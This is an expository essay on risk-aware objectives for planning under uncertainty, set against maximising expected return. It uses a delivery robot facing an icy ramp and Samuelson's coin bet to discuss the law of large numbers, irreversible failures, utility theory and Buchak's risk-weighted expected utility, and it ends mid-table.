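# Planning When There Is No Second Try: Expected Reward and Risk-Aware Objectives

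## Runs, returns and restarts

Planning under uncertainty is the problem of choosing a series of actions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Operations researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, and it arises in robotics, finance, medicine and logistics. The usual objective is to maximise the expected return, which is the average of all possible results weighted by their probability. A common defence of this objective is that someone who follows the same plan many times will get about the expected result per attempt. This defence looks weaker when someone can carry out a plan only once, or when the plan can go wrong irreparably. How much weaker it is, and what a planner should maximise instead, remain in dispute.

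### A small example

A delivery robot takes one parcel a day from a depot to a customer. Each delivery earns 10 points, minus 1 for each minute of delay. The road is safe but adds two minutes, so it always earns 8 points. The ramp adds no delay, but on one day in five its upper half is icy, and the robot cannot detect the ice until it reaches the landing halfway up. It can then continue, with a 50% chance of falling and delivering nothing, or turn back and take the road, which brings the total delay to six minutes and earns 4 points.

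The *states* of the problem are the situations the robot can be in: at the depot, on a dry landing, on an icy landing, back at the depot knowing about the ice, at the customer's door, or fallen. Its *actions* are the things it can do in a state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state, so "take the ramp" is not yet a policy because it doesn't cover the icy landing. The *return* is the total reward collected over one run of a policy.

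The policy of taking the road returns 8 every time. Taking the ramp and carrying on over any ice returns 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, an expected return of 9. Taking the ramp but turning back on ice returns 10 with probability 0.8 and 4 otherwise, an expected return of 8.8. A planner that maximises expected return will therefore send the robot over the ice.

The standard mathematical form for such problems is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a). The word "Markov" marks a restriction: the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on the route by which the robot got there. This is why "back at the depot, knowing about the ice" has to be a state of its own. For a policy π, a starting state s₀ and a run that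 ends at step T, the expected return is

V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ].

In *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how programs learn policies by trial and error, Murphy (2024) states the goal in this form and treats it as a case of maximising expected utility. That description fits only if the rewards are already on a utility scale, and rewards measured in points, dollars or minutes may not be. Many authors minimise total cost instead of maximising total reward, which changes only the sign.

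Expected return is also practical because a planner can calculate it backwards. On the icy landing, carrying on is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and turning back is worth 4, so the landing is worth 5. At the depot, the ramp is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, against 8 for the road. The planner needs only one number for each state and never has to list whole runs. This works because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making under Risk* (2026) notes that most criteria that depend on the full distribution of returns do not break into steps as easily.

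### Episodes and the resets between them

One trip by the robot is an *episode*. In Murphy's terms, an episode ends when the process enters an absorbing state, which leads only back to itself and gives no further reward. A new episode may then begin from a new starting state. In a continual task, the interaction could go on forever, so the average reward per step replaces the sum of rewards. Alternatively, a planner can keep the sum finite by multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. Murphy interprets this as assuming that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step.

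In the episodic model, the episode ends whether the robot falls or reaches the customer's door, and the next day's episode starts at the depot. Whoever writes the model has to decide whether this is realistic.

Much research assumes that the environment returns to its starting state after each trial. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* that learning algorithms typically need thousands or millions of trials, and that something has to reset the environment for each one. Episodic tasks usually provide a reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, which for a robot can mean every few seconds or minutes. If a person intervened every few hours or days instead, resets would come only every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps. When Sharma and colleagues made resets rare in a set of simulated tasks, both standard methods and methods designed to work without resets struggled,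 and the learners often got stuck in one part of the state space.

A *restart* means going back to a starting situation after a run. In a simulator or a board game, this takes almost no effort because nothing carries over from the earlier run. Other restarts take time, work or money. In robotics, according to *Leave no Trace* (2017), starting a new episode in effect means running a hard-coded reset routine or having a person reset the machine by hand. A robot that practises closing a door needs someone to open it again before each attempt, or needs a further skill to open it itself. A restart is impossible if nothing can bring the starting situation back. *You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks that allow just one attempt, such as retrieving an object from a building after a disaster, where the robot must get past unknown obstacles with nobody to intervene.

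Whether a mistake is final can depend on whether someone is there to fix it. Sharma and colleagues mention a robot arm that pushes an object out of its reach. The arm cannot recover the object by itself, but a technician in the room can easily put it back.

The delivery robot's best policy depends on the kind of restart. In the first case, a fall subtracts 6 points from the return because a technician has to fetch the robot and set it back on its wheels. In the second, a fall permanently wrecks the robot, which had 100 days of work ahead of it. The expected returns in the two cases are as follows.

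| Policy | One day, free restart | One day, each fall costs 6 | 100 days, a fall is final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the road | 8 | 8 | 800 |
| Take the ramp, carry on over ice | 9 | 8.4 | about 90 |
| Take the ramp, turn back on ice | 8.8 | 8.8 | 880 |

Turning back is the better choice when recovering from a fall deducts more than 2 points. If a fall is final, the policy that did best on a single day does worst by a wide margin, because under that policy the robot falls one day in ten and makes an average of only nine deliveries before its first fall.

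### The argument from one-off runs

In *Risk Aversion in Markov Decision Processes via Near-Optimal Chernoff Bounds*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) call the expected return a natural objective in many problems because of the law of large numbers, which states that the average of many independent, identically distributed results with a finite mean converges to that mean. The expectation is therefore a good guide for a planner that cares about the average return over a thousand independent runs. But if a game can be played only once, the law gives no assurance that the return will be close to its expectation, so they write that the expected return "might not be the best objective to optimize".

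Moldovan's doctoral dissertation, *Safety, Risk Awareness and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, calls the expected return "no longer an appropriate objective" when a planner cannot start over and a single result counts instead of the average of many. This claim is considerably stronger than "might not be the best". Losing the theorem's support removes one argument for using the expected return but doesn't show that it is inappropriate, so the stronger claim needs support from elsewhere.

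Moldovan and Abbeel give three reasons why a game may be playable only once. It may take a very long time, as investing for retirement does. The player may be unable to try again after losing, as in skydiving or crossing the road. Or independent copies of the game may not exist, as in the stock market.

These cases differ more than their shared label suggests. Someone saving for retirement can lose a third of the fund at forty and keep saving, but has only one working life and so can't average the outcome over several. Most people cross a road many thousands of times, but a fatal accident rules out all later crossings. An investor can make any number of trades, but a crash can hit many trades in the same market at once, so the results of a hundred trades may even out far less than those of a hundred separate coin tosses.

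Later work on planning has the same motivation. Meggendorfer (2022), in *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path*, studies how to reach a goal at the lowest total cost. He argues that the expectation alone gives little insight into tasks that take a long time or are carried out only once, such as saving for retirement or planning the path of a Mars rover. He objects that the policy with the best expectation may take any risk for a minimal gain in the average. The icy ramp is a mild case, in which the average rises by 0.2 points but there is a one in ten chance of delivering nothing.

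Some arguments for looking beyond the mean don't depend on a decision being made only once. *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making under Risk* argues that in finance, healthcare planning and safety-critical operations, the shape of the distribution of long-term returns often matters at least as much as its mean. For example, a hospital treats thousands of patients, but its planners may still care how badly the worst cases turn out.

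### Two questions

Moldovan and Abbeel motivate their work with an example that shows how easy it is to confuse two different worries. A traveller has to fly from Shreveport, Louisiana, to Rafael Hernández Airport in Puerto Rico for a meeting, and arriving late would be disastrous. Moldovan and Abbeel computed several plans from historical flight records. The plan with the lowest expected travel time, 12 hours and 21 minutes, has an 8% chance of taking 22 hours. A more cautious plan has a 99% chance of taking less than 16 hours and 19 minutes.

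Most people with a meeting to attend would probably choose the reliable route. But the calculation counts only hours of travel, not the effect of missing the meeting. If the planner adds a penalty for arriving too late for it, minimising the expected total may favour the reliable route, even without a risk-aware objective.

The first thing to check is whether the expected return includes everything that a failure destroys. It does in the table above, where the ice has an expected return of 90 when a fall is final, against 880 for the alternative, so maximizing expected return is enough to rule out the ice. A planner that scored each day as a separate episode would recommend the ice every morning, because its model wrongly assumes a reset after a fall and not because it averages over outcomes.

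An objective can also penalize a crash too heavily. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, trained a one-tenth-scale racing car that recovers from most crashes within seconds, and compared three ways of valuing a crash. If the crash counts as the end of the episode, the learner treats all the reward the car would collect after recovering as lost. They call this a hidden collision penalty, because it isn't written into the reward function, and show that it grows as recovery gets faster. If recovery counts as instantaneous, the crash is penalized too lightly, because the lost driving time is ignored. Their own method bases the penalty on the time the car actually loses.

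Honda and colleagues tested the cars on a simulated copy of their laboratory track. Cars trained as if recovery were instant crashed in every evaluation run. The crash rate was 70% for cars trained as if a crash ended the run, and 3% for cars trained with the researchers' method. Part of this improvement comes from a separate technique for stabilising the learning, rather than from penalising lost time. Without that technique, the crash rate rose to 50%. With a different learning algorithm, penalising lost time raised the average return on two simulated courses and lowered it on a third. Honda and colleagues assume that the car can recover from every crash, and leave irrecoverable failures to future work.

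Even when expected reward counts every consequence, there is still the question of whether the spread of results should matter too. Suppose the delivery robot is on its last day before being scrapped. A fall now destroys only today's parcel, so the figures of 9 for carrying on over the ice and 8.8 for turning back leave nothing out. But carrying on still has a one in ten chance of no delivery at all, and there are no later days on which better luck could make up for it.

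When there is no restart, both issues tend to arise together, because a failure destroys more and there are no later runs over which luck would even out. They need different remedies. A planner who has left some losses out of the calculation should add them, while one who has counted everything and still dislikes the gamble has to decide how much average return to give up for a narrower spread. Moldovan and Abbeel leave that choice open by proposing an objective with a single adjustable setting, which ranges from the plain expectation to the worst possible case.

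## What the law of large numbers does and does not justify

The argument for maximising expected return applies to someone who faces the same choice many times. It requires that the plays be independent and have the same distribution, with a finite mean. Their results must add up to a total, there must be enough of them, and no result can stop the player from continuing. The player must also value the total roughly in proportion to its size. Under these conditions, someone who always picks the option with the higher mean will almost certainly end up with more than someone who always picks the other option, and will be better off for it.

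The law of large numbers justifies only part of this argument. Suppose a single play has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The total of n independent plays has mean nμ and, because their variances add, standard deviation σ√n. Their average therefore has mean μ and standard deviation σ/√n. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the average misses μ by ε or more is at most σ²/(nε²), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. But the problem at hand determines whether the results add, whether n is large enough, whether the player survives and how the player values the total.

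### Samuelson's bet

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson recalled offering some colleagues a bet over lunch. Each could name a side of a coin, and would win $200 if it came up and lose $100 if it did not. One colleague declined because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would gladly take a hundred such bets. He explained that one toss was too few for the law of averages to work in his favour, but that a hundred would make it "a darn good bet".

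One bet has a mean of $50 and a standard deviation of $150. The other figures follow from the formulas above and the binomial distribution.

| Bets | Mean total | Standard deviation of total | Standard deviation of average | Chance of losing money | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $150 | $150 | 50% | $100 |
| 9 | $450 | $450 | $50 | 9% | $900 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $1,500 | $15 | 0.04% | $10,000 |
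| 10,000 | $500,000 | $15,000 | $1.50 | practically zero | $1,000,000 |

As the number of bets grows, the average result per bet varies less and the total varies more. The colleague was right that a hundred bets would rarely lose money, since he would have to win 33 tosses or fewer, which happens about once in 2,300 attempts. But the most he could lose has grown from $100 to $10,000, and the law of large numbers does not reduce that amount.

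### How many plays are enough

To compare two options, subtract the result of the worse one from the result of the better one in each play. Let this difference have mean m and standard deviation s. After n independent plays, the better option's lead has mean nm and standard deviation s√n, so its expected lead is

nm / (s√n) = √n / (s/m)

standard deviations above zero. The quantity s/m is the *spread-to-margin ratio*. When n equals its square, the expected lead is exactly one standard deviation, and the better option is ahead about 84% of the time if the total is roughly normally distributed. Four times as many plays raise this to about 98%.

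When Samuelson's bet is compared with not betting, the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean gain is 150/50 = 3, and its square is 9. About fifty bets are enough for a 99% chance of coming out ahead.

Other gambles take far longer. One example is a choice between a 1-in-100 chance of winning 101 points and a certain 1 point. The gamble has a mean of 1.01, so its margin is only 0.01, and its standard deviation is about 10. The ratio of standard deviation to margin is therefore about 1,000, and its square is about a million. After 10,000 plays, the gambler has only about a 51% chance of being ahead of someone who took the sure point every time.

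The square gives the order of magnitude of the number of plays needed for the advantage to become reliable. Before then, the gambler's chance of being ahead can rise or fall sharply with a few more plays. After 100 plays of this gamble, the other player has 100 and a single win pays 101, so the gambler has a 63% chance of being ahead. After 102 plays, the gambler needs at least two wins to be ahead, and the chance drops to 27%.

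The delivery robot on the icy ramp lies between these cases. If a fall loses the robot only that day's delivery, carrying on over the ice earns an average of 0.2 points a day more than turning back. The two policies earn the same on dry days, while on icy days carrying on either gains 6 points or loses 4. The daily difference has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, and the square of the ratio of that to the mean is about 130, so it takes about four months of daily deliveries before the better average shows with any reliability.

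Many decisions are made only once or a few times. For games played that rarely, Yekkehkhany, Murray and Nagi (2020), in *Risk-Averse Equilibrium for Games*, propose that players choose the strategy most likely to give the highest reward in a single round.

Samuelson had considered a similar rule, which picks whichever of two options will more probably leave the player better off. He objected that it would favour a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million. It can also lead to circular preferences. Let X be a 51% chance of gaining $1 and a 49% chance of losing $100, let Y be no bet, and let Z be a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of gaining $100. The rule ranks X above Y and Y above Z, because the higher-ranked option has a 51% chance of doing better in each case. But if X and Z are independent, Z does better than X about 74% of the time,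 so the rule also ranks Z above X. So if there are too few plays for the averaging argument to apply, that is not in itself a reason to maximise the chance of coming out ahead.

### Linked, unequal and interrupted plays

If a single toss decided all hundred of the colleague's bets, the mean would still be $5,000, but he would have a 50% chance of losing $10,000. Weaker correlation also limits how much averaging reduces risk. If n bets each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), which never falls below σ²ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the average for a hundred of Samuelson's bets is about $50 instead of $15, and adding more bets cannot bring it below $47.

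Dependence does less harm if it fades over time. *When to Accept a Sequence of Gambles* (Hammarlid, 2002) gives the example of a game that moves between two states, paying $2 for each visit to one and charging $1 for each visit to the other. The next move has a mean of +$0.50 from the paying state and −$0.125 from the charging state, so some individual plays are unfavourable. In the long run, the game spends 7/19 of its time in the paying state, and the average payoff settles at 2/19 of a dollar per move, or about 11 cents.

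The plays need not be identical either. The essay *Expected utility without the independence axiom* points out that the total of many different lotteries also bunches around its mean if their standard deviations have a common bound. Averaging fails when one play is far larger than the rest. If someone makes 99 of Samuelson's bets and then one at a thousand times the stakes, the last toss almost entirely determines the total, and the chance of an overall loss is back to about a half.

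Survival matters because the formulas assume that all n plays take place. In the classic gambler's ruin problem, play stops when the money runs out. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) models this problem as a Markov decision process in which the game ends when the gambler goes broke, reaches a cap, or chooses to quit and keep the money.

Suppose a gambler plays Samuelson's bet indefinitely and must stop when the money is gone. Let q be the chance that the gambler's money ever falls $100 below its current level. This happens if the gambler loses the next toss, or wins $200 and later falls by $300, so q = ½ + ½q³. The relevant solution is about 0.618. Someone who starts with $100 therefore has a 62% chance of eventually going broke, even though every bet is favourable. Starting with $1,000 reduces this to 0.618¹⁰, or about 0.8%, which is still almost twenty times the 0.04%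 in the table. Samuelson ruled out stopping early by holding the colleague to all hundred tosses and revealing only the final result.

The averaging argument fails for the robot if a fall is final. The robot would need about 130 days on the ramp for the higher daily average to show, and its chance of lasting that long if it carries on over ice is about one in a million.

The law of large numbers justifies maximising expected reward only if results also add across repetitions. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) criticises a textbook by Chernoff and Moses for advising readers to repeat any game with a favourable expectation because their money is eventually "bound to increase". This reasoning can fail when results multiply. In a coin flip discussed in *Sleeping Kelly* (2025), heads increases the stake by 50% and tails reduces it by 40%. The average gain is 5% per flip, but one head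 and one tail leave 90% of the original stake.

### An infinite mean

The St Petersburg game is an example of a gamble without a finite mean. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and receives $2 if the first head comes on the first flip, $4 if it comes on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible prize, multiplied by its probability, adds $1 to the expectation, and there are infinitely many possible prizes, so the expectation is infinite. Yet half of all games pay $2, and three-quarters pay $4 or less.

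According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in 1713. It is a paradox because maximising the expected payoff would justify paying any finite fee to play the game once.

Playing the St. Petersburg game many times doesn't produce a stable average. *Generalized St. Petersburg games revisited* (Gut and Martin-Löf, 2015) starts from William Feller's result that the total winnings from n games, divided by n log₂ n, converge in probability to 1. The average per game is therefore about log₂ n, or roughly $10 after a thousand games and $20 after a million. It keeps growing because a longer series is likely to include a rarer and larger prize. Feller's result suggests a fee that depends on the number of games, but as *The dimension of the St. Petersburg game* (2013) notes, it does not settle whether the game favours the player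 at that fee.

With a small change to the game, the usual law holds again. Gut and Martin-Löf consider prizes that grow by a factor r with each further flip. With a fair coin, the mean is finite whenever r is below 2. If the first prize is $2 and r is 1.9, the mean is $20, and the average prize over repeated plays converges to it. But the variance is still infinite, so the spread-to-margin ratio gives no finite number of plays.

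Real banks cannot pay unlimited prizes. If the largest prize is 2³⁰ dollars, a little over a billion, the original game has a mean of $31. With a $30 fee, the player gains $1 per game on average, but the standard deviation is about $57,000. It would take over three billion games for the expected total gain to equal the standard deviation of the total. The law of large numbers applies because the mean is finite, but nobody could play often enough to benefit from it.

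Eighteenth-century mathematicians looked for a solution in how people value money. Gabriel Cramer suggested in 1728 that sums beyond some limit bring no further benefit, or that the value of money grows with the square root of the amount. In his version of the game, where the prizes start at one coin, the square-root rule makes the game worth about 2.9 coins. Daniel Bernoulli used the logarithm instead. But a game whose prizes grow fast enough to offset the declining value of each extra coin again has an infinite expectation. In the modern version of the paradox, the prizes are in units of utility, and one response is to place an upper limit on utility.

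A mean can also fail to exist without being infinite. In the Pasadena game, the player wins 2ⁿ/n units if the first head comes on an odd-numbered flip n, and loses that amount if n is even. Adding each payoff times its probability in order gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, or about 0.69, but adding the same terms in a different order can give any other number. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran has proposed a weaker form of the expected-value rule for such cases, based on the fact that the average of a large, fixed number of plays is still likely to be close to 0.69.

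### Samuelson's theorem

The remaining premise is that the player values the total roughly in proportion to its size. Samuelson's colleague evidently didn't, since he minded losing $100 more than he valued gaining $200. Samuelson argued that someone in his position who consistently maximises expected utility should refuse the hundred bets too.

His theorem states that if someone would refuse a bet at every wealth level within a range, no series of independent bets of that kind can raise their expected utility, provided the series keeps their wealth within that range. The proof works backward from the last toss. After 99 tosses, whatever the colleague has won or lost, he is at a wealth level where he would refuse another, so the hundredth lowers his expected utility. Playing 99 tosses is therefore better than playing 100. By the same reasoning, 98 is better than 99, and so on down to none.

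Stefánsson (2018), in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, calculates that this requires the colleague to refuse the single bet at every wealth level from $9,900 below his current one to $19,800 above it, since the first 99 tosses could take him to either end.

One utility function that meets this condition is U(w) = −e^(−aw), where w is wealth and a sets the degree of risk aversion. With a = 0.005 per dollar, one bet multiplies the expected value of e^(−aw) by

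½e^0.5 + ½e^(−1) ≈ 1.0083.

A factor above 1 makes the player worse off, so this person refuses the bet, whatever their wealth. A hundred bets multiply the same quantity by 1.0083¹⁰⁰, or about 2.3, so they are much worse for this person than one bet, despite the 99.96% chance of a profit. About 95% of the resulting expected value comes from series with between 75 and 90 losing tosses, which together have a probability of about one in 3.5 million.

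Someone who would refuse Samuelson's bet over such a wide range of wealth is so cautious that they would also turn down an even chance of losing $139, no matter how large the prize for winning. The theorem is correct, but refusing the bet over that whole range is a much stronger commitment than refusing it once.

Adding up the utilities of the separate bets is the wrong way to reach Samuelson's conclusion. *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets* (2023) considers someone who, in a single choice, prefers a smaller reward to an even chance of $1,000. Adding single-bet utilities would recommend the smaller reward every time, no matter how many times the choice was repeated. The paper instead assigns a utility to the total and, because the total concentrates around its mean, concludes that the gamble with the higher mean is preferable for a large number of choices. Replacing the distribution of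 the total with its mean works for mildly curved utility functions, but for the exponential one above, the rare results that this approximation leaves out determine which choice is better.

Some critics reject expected utility theory because of this example. The psychologist Lola Lopes thought it was sensible to refuse one bet and accept a hundred, and considered it a flaw in the theory that it implies otherwise. Stefánsson traces the disagreement to a principle he calls *event-wise dominance*. In this case, it implies that if the colleague would rather not add a hundredth bet, whatever the result of the first 99, he must prefer 99 bets to 100. A critic can reply that the 100 bets turn out better than the 99 whenever he wins the last toss. Stefánsson concludes that people who think expected utility theory allows too little risk aversion have good reason to reject the principle, and with it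 the claim that the colleague was irrational.

### Adding risks and subdividing them

Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked to split the single bet into a hundred smaller ones, each to win $2 or lose $1. The colleague had instead asked for a hundred bets at the original stakes, which adds risks together.

| Offer | Mean total | Standard deviation | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
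| One bet of $200 against $100 | $50 | $150 | $100 |
| A hundred bets of $200 against $100 | $5,000 | $1,500 | $10,000 |
| A hundred bets of $2 against $1 | $50 | $15 | $100 |

Splitting the single bet into a hundred independent small ones keeps the same mean and largest possible loss but cuts the standard deviation to a tenth. Almost any smooth utility function is close to a straight line over such small stakes, so a bet that is favourable in dollars is also favourable in utility. Even the cautious person with a = 0.005 accepts, because each small bet multiplies the expected value of e^(−aw) by about 0.9975, and a hundred of them multiply it by 0.78.

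Samuelson applied the same distinction to insurance, where the protection comes from sharing the risks among more people. A company that doubles the number of ships it insures doubles the range of its possible losses. If it also doubles the number of its owners, the largest possible loss per owner stays the same and large losses become less likely.

He also compared a lottery that has sold all its tickets with a casino. The lottery's owner is certain to profit whichever ticket wins, but a run of bad luck can bankrupt the casino even though the odds favour it. A planner whose only protection is repetition faces the same kind of risk as the casino.

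### When a long series becomes acceptable

Samuelson warned alongside his theorem that a long series of bets might well be worth taking if the player would accept the single bet at higher wealth levels and losses at lower levels do not carry an infinite penalty.

This can happen when a person counts losses more heavily than gains. If each dollar below their starting wealth counts 3.5 times as much as a dollar above it, one bet is worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 350 = −75, so the person refuses it. Two bets are worth −25 and three are worth about +56. This matches the colleague's answer, since he told Samuelson that he would not take two tosses either. The theorem does not apply, because the person would accept a single bet once they were $100 ahead, when another loss could no longer take them below their starting wealth.

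Samuelson had anticipated a utility function with such a corner but called the point a quibble, because a small gift of money would move the person away from the corner. His reply assumes that the corner stays at a fixed level of wealth. If it moves with the person's wealth, so that each new loss hurts again, utility no longer depends on final wealth alone and the theorem does not apply.

Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, argued that accepting a series of bets that one would reject individually is consistent with expected utility theory and "quite usual". In Hammarlid's account, Ross calls a series of bets good if the bets are independent and their means all exceed some fixed positive amount. A utility function has the *eventual acceptance property* if, for every good series, the person would accept some finite number of the bets together. Whelan, whose own result follows, summarises Ross's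 conditions as a limit on how much utility a player can lose and no limit on how much they can gain. Hammarlid describes the condition on losses more loosely, as an exponential bound on how fast utility falls.

As a series of bets gets longer, the chance of an overall loss shrinks exponentially, while the largest possible loss grows. In Hammarlid's version, the series eventually becomes acceptable if the harm done by losses grows more slowly than their probability shrinks. For Samuelson's bet, it is enough that more money is better at some point and that the disutility of losing x dollars never exceeds Ce^(γx), for some constant C and some γ below about 0.0048. The exponential person with a = 0.005 is just outside this limit and refuses any number of bets, but with a = 0.004 they would accept even a single one.

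Ross requires a utility function to accept every good series of bets, so all exponential utility functions fail his test. However small the risk-aversion coefficient a is, some bet has a positive mean but enough spread that a person with that utility function would refuse a series of any length. Hammarlid asks only whether a given utility function will accept a given series, and many pairs of utility function and series pass that test.

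### The wealth needed to accept more bets

Economists commonly assume that people become more willing to take a given bet as they get richer, an assumption called *decreasing absolute risk aversion*. Samuelson's warning suggested that this might overturn his result. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, found that the result still holds for people poor enough to refuse the single bet.

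Whelan begins with bets small enough for a second-order approximation of the utility function. Absolute risk aversion is r(W) = −U″(W)/U′(W), the curvature of utility at wealth W relative to its slope. A person is then indifferent to taking N bets with mean μ and standard deviation σ when

r(W) = 2μ / (σ² + Nμ²).

The right-hand side falls as N rises, so accepting more bets requires lower risk aversion. If risk aversion decreases with wealth, a person must be richer to accept more bets. The approximation is less reliable for large stakes, so Whelan also calculated exact thresholds for utility functions of the form W^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ measures risk aversion relative to wealth. He considered only people who would have at least $1 left after losing every toss. The thresholds for Samuelson's bet with γ = 2 include the following.

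| Number of bets | Wealth needed to accept them | Wealth needed to have $1 left after losing them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $401 | $101 |
| 2 | $435 | $201 |
| 5 | $580 | $501 |
| 8 | $815 | $801 |
| 11 | $1,103 | $1,101 |

Someone with $420 would accept one bet and refuse two. The reason the threshold rises changes as bets are added, as the last column shows. For two bets, most of the required wealth comes from risk aversion. For eleven, anyone who can cover the worst case with $3 left over will accept, so nearly all of the increase by that point comes from the rule against negative wealth.

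This rule also explains much of the contrast with Ross, whose results allow a poor person to take many bets and run up large debts. With γ above 1, utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so no number of favourable tosses can make up for a chance of ending with nothing. The wealth thresholds also depend on Whelan's choice of γ. *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1* (2025) argues that values outside the range 0.75 to 1.15 imply choices that hardly anyone would make. At γ = 1, the same pattern holds at lower wealth, with thresholds of $200 for one bet and about $249 for two.

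A hundred bets could cost Samuelson's colleague $10,000, so in Whelan's model he needs at least $10,001 to be eligible for them. At that wealth, he would refuse the hundred bets only if γ exceeded 8.5, and the single bet only if γ exceeded 48. No value of γ therefore explains why he would refuse one bet but accept a hundred. Whelan suspects that he was averse to losses as such, or was joking.

The colleague would have had a better case if he had asked for the right to stop. Whelan cites a result by Christian Gollier that people with decreasing risk aversion may accept a bet as part of an optional series when they would refuse it alone. Take someone with $390 and γ = 2, who would refuse both a single bet and a fixed pair. They should accept a first toss if they can then choose whether to take a second. After a win they have $590 and will play again, and after a loss they have $290 and will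 stop. This plan has a slightly higher expected utility than keeping the $390. The benefit comes from choosing again after seeing the first result, since two tosses are far too few for the law of large numbers to matter.

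## Whether a single decision needs a different rule

Maximising an expectation can be defended even for a gamble that will take place only once. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few conditions ranks those gambles by the expectation of some utility. Their result does not rest on the law of large numbers, which concerns repeated trials.

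### From axioms to an expectation

Textbooks usually give four conditions, or axioms. *Completeness* means the person can compare any two gambles. *Transitivity* means if they prefer L to M and M to N, they prefer L to N. *Continuity* means for any such L, M and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. *Independence* means if they prefer L to M, they prefer a 30% chance of L to a 30% chance of M when both come with the same 70% chance of N, and likewise for any other percentages.

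The delivery robot's last day at work shows how these conditions lead to an expectation. Turning back on ice gives 10 points with probability 0.8 and 4 points otherwise, while carrying on gives 10 points with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. The owner assigns a utility of 1 to 10 points and 0 to no points. To place 4 points on this scale, the owner imagines a gamble between 10 points and nothing, and adjusts the chance of winning until the gamble is as good as 4 points for certain. If that chance is 55%, 4 points have a utility of 0.55.

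By independence, the owner can replace the 4 points with that gamble wherever they occur. Turning back is then as good as a single gamble with a 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.91 chance of 10 points. Carrying on gives a 0.9 chance, so the robot should turn back. These expected utilities are also probabilities of getting the best outcome today, so the owner can compare them without imagining further days over which the results would average out.

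Carrying on has the higher expected points, 9 against 8.8. The ranking reverses under expected utility because this owner's utility is not proportional to points. The first 4 points add 0.55 and the next 6 add only 0.45. A utility function is *concave* if each further unit adds less than the one before. In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019), the philosopher Johanna Thoma gives the example of Samuelson's bet, an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The bet gains $50 on average, but someone with $100 whose utility is the square root of their wealth should refuse it, because their utility is 10 if they refuse and their expected utility is about 8.66 if they accept.

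Playing only once is therefore a much stronger objection to maximising expected reward than to maximising expected utility. Moldovan's claim that the expected return is "no longer an appropriate objective" without a restart is plausible if the return is in dollars or points. But if the return is already on a utility scale that reflects the agent's attitude to gambles, the axioms support maximising its expected value as much for one run as for a thousand.

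But this support is limited. The theorem places few limits on the shape of the utility function, so it requires the robot's owner to be consistent but leaves open how cautious to be. An owner who valued 4 points at 0.45 would also satisfy the axioms, and would send the robot over the ice. The defence also works only for someone who accepts the axioms, and critics have attacked the independence axiom most.

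### Risk-weighted expected utility

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known objection to independence in 1953. In this version of his example, the columns are three events with the stated probabilities.

| Option | 89% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $2 million | nothing |
| C | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
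| D | nothing | $2 million | nothing |

In choices of this form, many people prefer A to B and D to C. Independence rules out that combination. A and B give the same result in the first column, as do C and D, and in the other two columns the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D. Someone who makes these choices can reply that the first column does matter, because choosing B over A means giving up a guaranteed million. With C and D the person will probably get nothing anyway, so doubling the prize is worth an extra 1% chance of nothing.

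The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that permits this answer in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). To calculate the *risk-weighted expected utility*, or REU, of a gamble, list its possible utilities from worst to best as u₁, u₂, …, uₙ. Let pⱼ be the probability of getting at least uⱼ. Then

REU = u₁ + (u₂ − u₁) r(p₂) + (u₃ − u₂) r(p₃) + … + (uₙ − uₙ₋₁) r(pₙ).

The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. This *risk function* never decreases, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the calculation gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is below p, uncertain improvements get less weight than their probability, and the person can be risk-averse even if their utility is proportional to money. According to Thoma, Buchak interprets r as a fairly stable trait,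 somewhere between prudence and venturesomeness.

Buchak often uses r(p) = p². With utility equal to money in millions, A has an REU of 1 and B has 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, so A ranks higher. C has 0.11² = 0.0121 and D has 2 × 0.10² = 0.02, so D ranks higher. If the chance of reaching some level in one play is p, the chance that two independent plays both reach it is p². With this function, the REU is therefore the expected result of the worse of two independent plays.

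For someone with this risk function and utility proportional to money, Samuelson's bet has an REU of −100 + 300 × 0.5² = −25. Several bets taken together have the following values.

| Number of bets | Expected gain | REU with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | −$25 |
| 2 | $100 | −$12.50 |
| 3 | $150 | about $9.40 |
| 100 | $5,000 | about $4,155 |

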